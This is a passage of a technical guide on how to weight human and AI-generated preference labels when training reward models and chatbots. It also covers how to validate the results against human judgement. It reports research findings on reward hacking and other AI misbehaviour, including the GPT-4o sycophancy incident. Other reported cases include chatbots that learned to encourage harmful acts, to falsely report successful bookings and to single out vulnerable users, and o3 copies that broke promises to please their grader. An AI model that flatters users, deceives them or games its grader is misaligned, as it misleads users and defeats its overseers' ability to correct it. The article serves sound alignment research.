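They also ran a small test that bears directly on weighting. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, instead of once, left the gold score unchanged. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Repetition is one of the ways to raise a source's effective weight, and here it added nothing, because the reward model had no new information to learn from. (There was no second source in this test for the repeated labels to outvote.)

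Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random answers on the basis of $M$ comparisons, and prove that the average gain in true score can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' true scores and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the team allows. The fraction $p$ describes how many of the possible answers are relevant to a given question, so it stands for how well a comparison made on one question carries over to others.

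Because of the logarithm, the returns from extra labels diminish quickly. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the limit by 41% if $p$ is 1%, but by only 22% if $p$ is 100%. These figures assume that all 500,000 comparisons come from the right judge, and the team's model labels do not come from that judge.

The formula also implies a point at which to stop optimising. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the original chatbot can't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. With 5,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, that point is a KL divergence of 4.6, equivalent to picking the best of about 270 answers. A team with few labels should therefore optimise less, however it weights them.

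Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data size by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measuring the highest true score each could reach, as judged by a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. It fitted almost as well when a third of the labels had been flipped at random. A curve based on $\log M$ did nearly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected among existing answers rather than training a policy, and no people took part.

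The proof assumes that the team chooses its comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about how good the answers are. That assumption need not hold for a team that collects labels during training.

### Old labels cannot correct new behaviour

Suppose all 5,000 human labels are for answers of 100 to 300 words, and people preferred longer answers within that range. The reward model learns to add 1 point for every 100 words. The policy then starts writing padded 900-word answers, and the reward model scores them 6 points above good 300-word answers.

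Multiplying the weight of the human labels by 100 doesn't help, because none of them covers a 900-word answer. The extra weight only makes the reward model more confident that longer answers are better. As with drift over repeated rounds, the remedy is to have people judge the current policy's answers.

Suppose a person compares the two kinds of answer and picks the shorter one, a choice the reward model had given a probability of only 0.25%. At equal loss weights, this new label pulls about eight times as hard as an old label that the reward model already fits by 2 points, and it pulls on the part of the model that is wrong.

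In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games from recorded expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips, which the system collected throughout training. To see what happens without fresh labels, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

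New agents trained on a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still changing, though a finished model ought to be easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes that kept the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed. During ordinary training, new comparisons had closed such loopholes soon after agents began to use them, and the researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Human error is an unlikely explanation, because a program that knew the game score supplied most of the study's labels. The frozen reward models had also received their full quota of labels, but on the behaviour of a different agent.

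The best evidence from real people comes from Bai and colleagues, who retrained their reward models and chatbots about once a week and had crowdworkers use the newest versions to produce more comparisons. To check that the gains didn't come only from more data, they trained two chatbots with identical settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: early models, answers selected by an early reward model, and the regularly updated chatbots.

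Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. Human labels had 100% of the weight in training both chatbots, but people had judged different behaviour for each. The test measured helpfulness, not reward hacking, and part of the benefit may come from people having seen better answers. It still suggests that replacing old human labels with fresh ones can work better than keeping them all.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the size of the benefit. If a team covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by

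$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 with a single reward model, at $d = 2.7$. Replacing the reward model once, halfway to that distance, adds 0.94. This assumes that the new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the original one, which requires enough fresh labels. The gains from more frequent replacement also can't continue indefinitely, because the formula fails at very short distances.

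Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both models far more often, adjusting the reward model and then the 9-billion-parameter chatbot after every 64 comparisons. For each question, the chatbot wrote sixteen answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each possible pair would win. The system then requested feedback on the pair for which these predictions varied most. For example, when the question was whether a comment was positive or negative, it chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two differently worded ways of saying "positive".

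With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a chatbot trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. Frequent updates alone gave part of the gain, and the choice of pairs gave the rest. Earlier methods with frequent updates tended to collapse partway through training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. They extrapolate that the saving would be thousandfold at a million comparisons.

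A simulator, rather than people, picked the winners during training and graded the final chatbots. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Any answer that exploited a fault in the simulator would therefore have counted as a success. The experiment is strong evidence that models learn a judge's preferences faster from fresh, well-chosen labels, but it can't show that such labels prevent reward hacking.

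This gives the chatbot team a reason to hold back part of its 5,000-label budget. The full budget would cover 78 updates of 64 comparisons each, or several larger rounds. The fresh labels would still need extra weight, because the model labels would far outnumber them. Giving every old label the same extra weight would mostly reinforce what the reward model has already learned. Similarly, raising the share of real experience hid the collapsed simulator rewards but didn't fix them.

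### When people reward the wrong behaviour

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the weight given to each affects how the models behave. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

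A new signal can have this effect even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose the primary signal provides 80% of the total influence, and the team adds another signal half as strong as the primary one. The total grows by 40%, and the primary signal's share falls to 57%. OpenAI gives no such figures, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It also changed other things at the same time, including the use of memory and fresher data, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But thumbs-up ratings are human labels, and giving them more weight appears to have made the model worse.

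Small-scale tests before the launch did not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the new version liked it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced more extreme versions of this failure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users tempted by drugs or violence rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

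In the therapy-style setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable to such tactics. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Keeping the share of bad labels small does not prevent this, because a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can gain extra reward from the 2% without losing any from the 98%, even when reward is averaged over all users.

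The researchers also tried something close to the remedy in the four-step argument by mixing in existing preference data on safety, including comparisons from Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Most of the old labels presumably had nothing to do with the tactics that the simulated users rewarded, so this looks like another failure of coverage.

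Having an AI judge discard harmful conversations before training was somewhat more effective, and the model's labels corrected some of the faults in simulated human approval. But the judge missed a new problem in the booking task, where the chatbot stopped lying about its success and began talking users out of booking at all.

Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can use only tactics that work on people in general. Training on human feedback can still produce such tactics. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on human feedback learned to mislead real labellers about factual and coding questions. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human comparisons to look as if it was grasping a ball.

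People can also mislead a system while trying to help it. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which taught some agents to repeat fruitless movements. In three of the nine games, human labels gave clearly worse results than programmed ones. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke their chatbot and pick the more harmful of its answers. The data contained many examples of what not to do but few good responses to difficult requests, and early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

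The chatbot team should therefore give each kind of human label its own weight, because a user's immediate reaction, a paid labeller's quick choice and a careful judgement made with time to check the facts have different biases. Moving weight from a model judge that penalises flattery to users who enjoy it would be a mistake, even though it would raise the total human weight.

### Models that follow their grader

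The failures described so far involve errors in the reward. A policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what people want, such a policy behaves exactly like one that follows people's intentions, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another version on documents with these preferences reversed. They used documents because models often recognise preferences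 stated in the instructions as a test.

Each version then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. An early copy of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

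The researchers found a similar, smaller trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the preferences concerned harmless matters of style. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader when the documents described a conflict between it and users or developers, but changed little when the conflict was between two other parties. The trend therefore seems to be specific to graders rather than a growing willingness to believe the documents. It appeared in only some tasks. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

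The o3 run aimed at improving capabilities, so the study doesn't compare human and model labels, but it does show a limit on what any choice of weights can achieve. Better weights make the grader more faithful to human judgement, which improves behaviour wherever the policy predicts that this grader will score it. But a policy that follows the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the people behind it, so training can't penalise the first for the difference. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might stop working once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models in their study were too weak to do.

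### A little human feedback and a great deal of experience

Richard Sutton, who introduced Dyna, and David Silver are the most optimistic about giving human feedback a small weight. In 2025 they proposed that future agents should learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. For example, if a user asked an agent for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

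The proposal is more reasonable than it would seem from the number of labels alone. If ten satisfaction reports among a million steps of experience change the reward function, they change the reward for every later step. PEBBLE relies on the same effect when it recomputes all its stored rewards after each round of human comparisons.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the arrangement makes the user's reported satisfaction the final target, which a sufficiently capable agent could raise by deceiving or pressuring the user. Developers can fix such behaviour by adjusting the reward, but only while they can detect the manipulation and the agent can't stop them. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference whether the agent reasons explicitly about its reward or comes to regard manipulation as normal, since the behaviour is the same.

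This objection concerns future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Byrnes considered o3's dishonesty a minor fault that companies could train away, because flagrant lying is as easy to penalise as a wrong answer in mathematics.

Some replies are more hopeful. One is that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems, since an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't much use. If so, the tools would exist by the time they mattered most. Another is that people don't always pursue reward this way. Few mathematicians would take a drug that made them feel as if they had proved a famous theorem, so some form of learning must be able to produce goals that such a shortcut wouldn't satisfy. Byrnes himself suggests building in something like human social instincts so that the agent cares about people directly, though nobody yet knows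 how to specify those instincts.

Others doubt that fixes found in testing will hold, because reward hacking may return in more extreme situations even after developers remove every kind they can find. Byrnes answers that an agent that never stops learning soon gains experience of any new situation, but he makes an exception for actions that can't be undone. Critics add that an agent's circumstances might change faster than people can revise its reward.

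The smaller experiments support part of each position. In Ibarz and colleagues' games, a modest flow of new labels corrected a great deal of autonomous learning, as Silver and Sutton would hope. But the loopholes were visible on the screen, the labels came from a reliable judge, and a bad game did no harm. Williams and colleagues' simulated users couldn't see that the booking had failed, and each approval they gave made the chatbot worse. Whether a little human feedback is enough depends less on its share of the training data than on whether people can recognise a failure in time to correct it.

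## Checking that learned behaviour still matches human judgement

During training, a team has to keep showing people the system's latest behaviour. The team also has to keep some human labels out of training, because a system usually looks good on the labels it learned from.

### Three sets of human labels

The chatbot team could divide its 5,000 human labels into 3,500 for training, 500 for tuning (choosing the weight and deciding when to stop) and 1,000 for a final test. All comparisons of answers to the same question should go into the same set. Otherwise the reward model could do well on the test by memorising answers from the other sets.

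The labels used to choose the weight can't also be used to test it, because picking the best of several results favours lucky ones. Suppose five weights are equally good, and each gives a reward model that agrees with people 70% of the time. On 500 labels, the measured rate is typically off by 2 points. If the five errors were independent, the best-looking weight would seem about 2.4 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller, because all five weights are tested on the same 500 labels. Results on the final test set become inflated in the same way if the team looks at the result, changes the weight and tests again.

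The rule also applies to simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recommend improving a simulated user with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another.

### Blind comparisons of the current policy

The stored labels test the reward model on answers that already existed when people judged them. Testing the policy takes new comparisons:

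1. Train one policy for each of several human weights, such as 0%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 100%, and keep the other settings the same.
2. At fixed points in training, give every policy the same new questions.
3. Show people each answer next to one from the starting chatbot, in random order and without saying which is which.
4. Compare the two or three best policies directly with each other.
5. After choosing a weight, run the final test once, on questions that played no part in the choice.

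The policies trained on only one source show whether mixing the two helped at all.

The checks have to come often enough to catch a policy that has started to exploit its reward. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated user for fooling a classifier that separated real users' messages from generated ones. With a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so a human check every 100 steps would have come too late. The researchers then retrained the classifier every 25 steps. Frequent checks can be small, since 50 comparisons are enough to reveal a collapse, though not a slight decline.

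### What to measure

**Agreement with people** means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Suppose each person picks the majority's choice 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), and even a perfect predictor of the majority agrees with any one person only 80% of the time. A reward model that agrees with individuals 72% of the time is therefore only 8 points below this ceiling. The ceiling is lower on harder tasks, such as Banerjee and colleagues' summaries, where two people agreed only 60% of the time.

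A fair way to compare an AI judge with people is to leave out one person at a time and measure how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this with three raters and 150 chatbot responses. The raters didn't know which model or training step a response came from, or the AI judge's score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge scored 0.786 and the people 0.807. In a similar test with 288 participants, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, but did at least as well as the left-out person 84.1% of the time.

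**Win rates** need a rule for ties, because ties can affect how closely human and AI verdicts appear to match. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges preferred a trained policy to the original in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, while the human majority preferred it in 50.7%. People preferred the original in 8.7% of comparisons and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the AI judges' majority verdicts.

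**Calibration** is the match between a reward model's confidence and people's actual choices. The team sorts test comparisons into groups by predicted probability and calculates

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,|c_b - h_b|$$

where $c_b$ is the average predicted probability in group $b$, $h_b$ is how often people made the predicted choice, and $w_b$ is the group's share of the comparisons. Suppose half the predictions average 60% and people agree with 58% of them, while the other half average 95% and people agree with 75%. The error is 11 points, nearly all of it from the confident half. In that half, a 95% prediction means a score gap of 2.9, although people's choices justify a gap of only 1.1, so the policy gets far too much reward for the favoured answer.

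This check works only if the test set keeps every person's vote, because keeping only the majority's choice would make an overconfident model look accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that combining annotators' votes on hateful and offensive posts produced models that were overconfident on the posts people disagreed about. However, it covered only one dataset and one kind of model.

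**Results by topic and by group of annotators** can reveal problems that the average hides. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which models predicted the majority's preferences well and a minority's badly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test labels come from one group, which the reward model matches 80% of the time, and 100 come from another, which it matches 50% of the time. The average is 77%, even though the model does no better than chance for the second group. With only 100 labels, that group's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the team should deliberately collect more test labels from small groups. Giving human feedback more weight overall may not help small groups, because most of the human training labels also come from the larger group.

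**Accuracy** needs its own test, on questions with checkable answers, because people can approve of a wrong answer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four chatbots blind. People preferred the two chatbots trained on human preferences. An AI grader also scored those two half a point higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations of the same length. Human approval alone would not have revealed this sycophancy, just as it didn't when OpenAI's early testers liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

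### How many comparisons are enough

Near a 50% win rate, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points for $n$ independent comparisons. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

| Comparisons | Margin of error | Lowest win rate that is clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 64% |
| 400 | 5 points | 55% |
| 2,048 | 2 points | 52% |

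Suppose the team compares the policy trained with 80% human weight directly with the one trained with 95%, and people prefer the first in 212 of 400 comparisons. Its win rate is 53%, with a range of about 48% to 58%. Because the range includes 50%, the test doesn't show which weight is better. If the true rate is 53%, the team would need about 2,200 comparisons, costing about $2,900 at $1.30 each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may be better to keep the 80% weight, which the test suggests is at most slightly worse, and spend the money on fresh training labels.

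Comparing each policy with the starting chatbot instead would be less precise, despite using twice as many comparisons. With 400 comparisons per policy, the difference between their win rates would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

Several judgements from one person also give less information than the same number from different people. If 40 people make 10 judgements each, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 400 comparisons give about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to almost 7.

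*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained assistants with an untrained one. The first was trained with an AI model that played the user, and the second with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. In a blind study, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side, giving at least 450 judgements per pair. People couldn't separate the first assistant from the untrained one, which it beat 50.6% of the time (range 46.5% to 54.9%). The second beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time (range 54.3% to 61.8%), so the study was large enough to detect that improvement.

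### Why an AI judge can favour a related policy

Between rounds of human comparisons, teams often use an AI judge. The results can be circular if the judge is related to the model that supplied the training labels. Training on those labels moves the policy toward the tone and layout that model prefers, and a judge with similar preferences then gives the policy higher scores for that style, whether or not people like it.

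Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this by having several AI models each answer 30,000 questions. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each model's answers, then had the AI models judge these "students". Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

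The average score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were both teachers and judges. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same developers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero. When the AI models only labelled pairs of answers for DPO, as the chatbot team's AI model does, the score was 5.2%. The effect was stronger on subjective questions than in mathematics. It grew with the share of synthetic data, and there was no safe threshold.

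The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But a small classifier identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove either the style or the formatting roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that response style and a judge's own training data affect its preference for its own answers.

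*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias without any shared training labels. Four families of open models answered 194 questions and judged one another's answers, but no model judged its own. Models gave answers from their own family 6.7 points more support than other judges did, and controlling for blind human verdicts didn't remove the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since judges assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of text in same-family answers as in answers from other families.

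Their study also shows how to measure the bias. Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families mixes favouritism with differences in answer quality. Measured this way, Qwen, the strongest family, looked heavily biased, and Yi, the weakest, looked almost fair. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers gave a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The chatbot team can do the same by keeping its policy's answers fixed and changing the judge.

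*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) used this kind of check, scoring the same policies with a judge from another developer and getting the same winner. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), simple AI judges gave the policies they were training higher and higher scores while a stronger AI judge's scores fell. But a second AI judge can't reveal biases that AI judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models' rankings agreed more with each other (0.55) than with people's (0.29).

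Prediction-powered inference can correct the AI judge's estimate of the win rate by using human verdicts on a random sample of the same comparisons. Li and colleagues found that adjusting a judge's scores with held-out data cut its bias towards related models from 17.8 points to 7.3, while changing its instructions didn't help.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can distort the test twice, first by steering the conversation and then by rating it. Kirk and colleagues measured both by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's profile and stated values. The simulated users' overall ranking of the four chatbots closely matched people's, but they were poor at predicting individuals:

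| Who chose | Matched the person's favourite of four |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user shown the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The same person, by a second measure | 68.8% |

The version that read the real conversations also put the two best chatbots in the wrong order. People had found these two almost equally good, and a team choosing between two reasonable weights faces a similarly close comparison. Simulated users who held their own conversations also favoured the chatbot presented first, ranking it best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, while people showed only a slight preference for the last. AI judges are also affected by order. In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A team should therefore run every AI comparison in both orders.

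Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were more polite than real customers and gave more information at the start. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

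Changing the simulator can affect the result as much as a real improvement would. In *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), switching simulators raised an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A simulator can also hide poor results for one group. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

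For human values, how users react to disagreement matters more than politeness. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A chatbot could do well with this simulator and still give in to real users who are wrong. Other simulators, including two based on Claude models, responded to disagreement more like people but pushed back too often. An AI judge classified all the replies.

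Simulators that learn from real conversations sound more human. In Gul and colleagues' tests, 71.8% of such a simulator's conversations passed as human on at least one of three detectors, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol playing a user. In *TRACER* (2026), people identified general AI models over 98% of the time but did no better than chance (49.5%) with a specially trained simulator. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 10 simulation tests, although AI judges provided some of the scores. Sounding human doesn't guarantee that a simulator prefers the same answers as people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found that 24 simulators covered the range of real behaviour poorly.

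*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluation. That conclusion is reasonable for ranking clearly different chatbots, but Suh and colleagues' results show the danger of testing an assistant with the simulator it was trained on. Their first assistant's score with its training simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, although people liked it no better than before. It scored only 72.9 with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Testing with a second simulator can therefore help the team spot a misleading score before paying for human comparisons.

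### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the causes below are the first ones to check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward score rises while human approval falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Go back to an earlier version, have people judge the current answers, and retrain the reward model on those labels |
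| Training loss on human labels is near zero, but held-out loss is poor | The reward model has memorised human labels that it saw too often | Repeat them less, stop training earlier, and collect new labels |
| Value estimates keep growing while actual rewards don't | Learning rates are too high, or too many updates on old data are spreading overestimates | Lower the rates, make fewer updates per real step, and add a few accurate simulated steps that follow the current policy |
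| Approval rises while accuracy falls | People are rewarding flattery or confident mistakes | Give quick ratings less weight, and give labellers time and tools to check facts |
| An AI judge reports gains that people don't see | The judge shares the labelling model's tastes, or favours length | Use an unrelated judge, and correct its win rate with human comparisons |
| The average is good, but one group or topic does badly | The labels mostly reflect other people or questions | Collect labels from that group or topic, and set its weight separately |
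| The policy does well with simulated users but not with people | The simulator is too cooperative, or the policy has learned its habits | Train the simulator on real conversations, and test with a different one |
| Results improve every time the simulated share falls | The simulator or its reward predictions may be faulty | Compare its predictions with real outcomes and human ratings before changing the weight |
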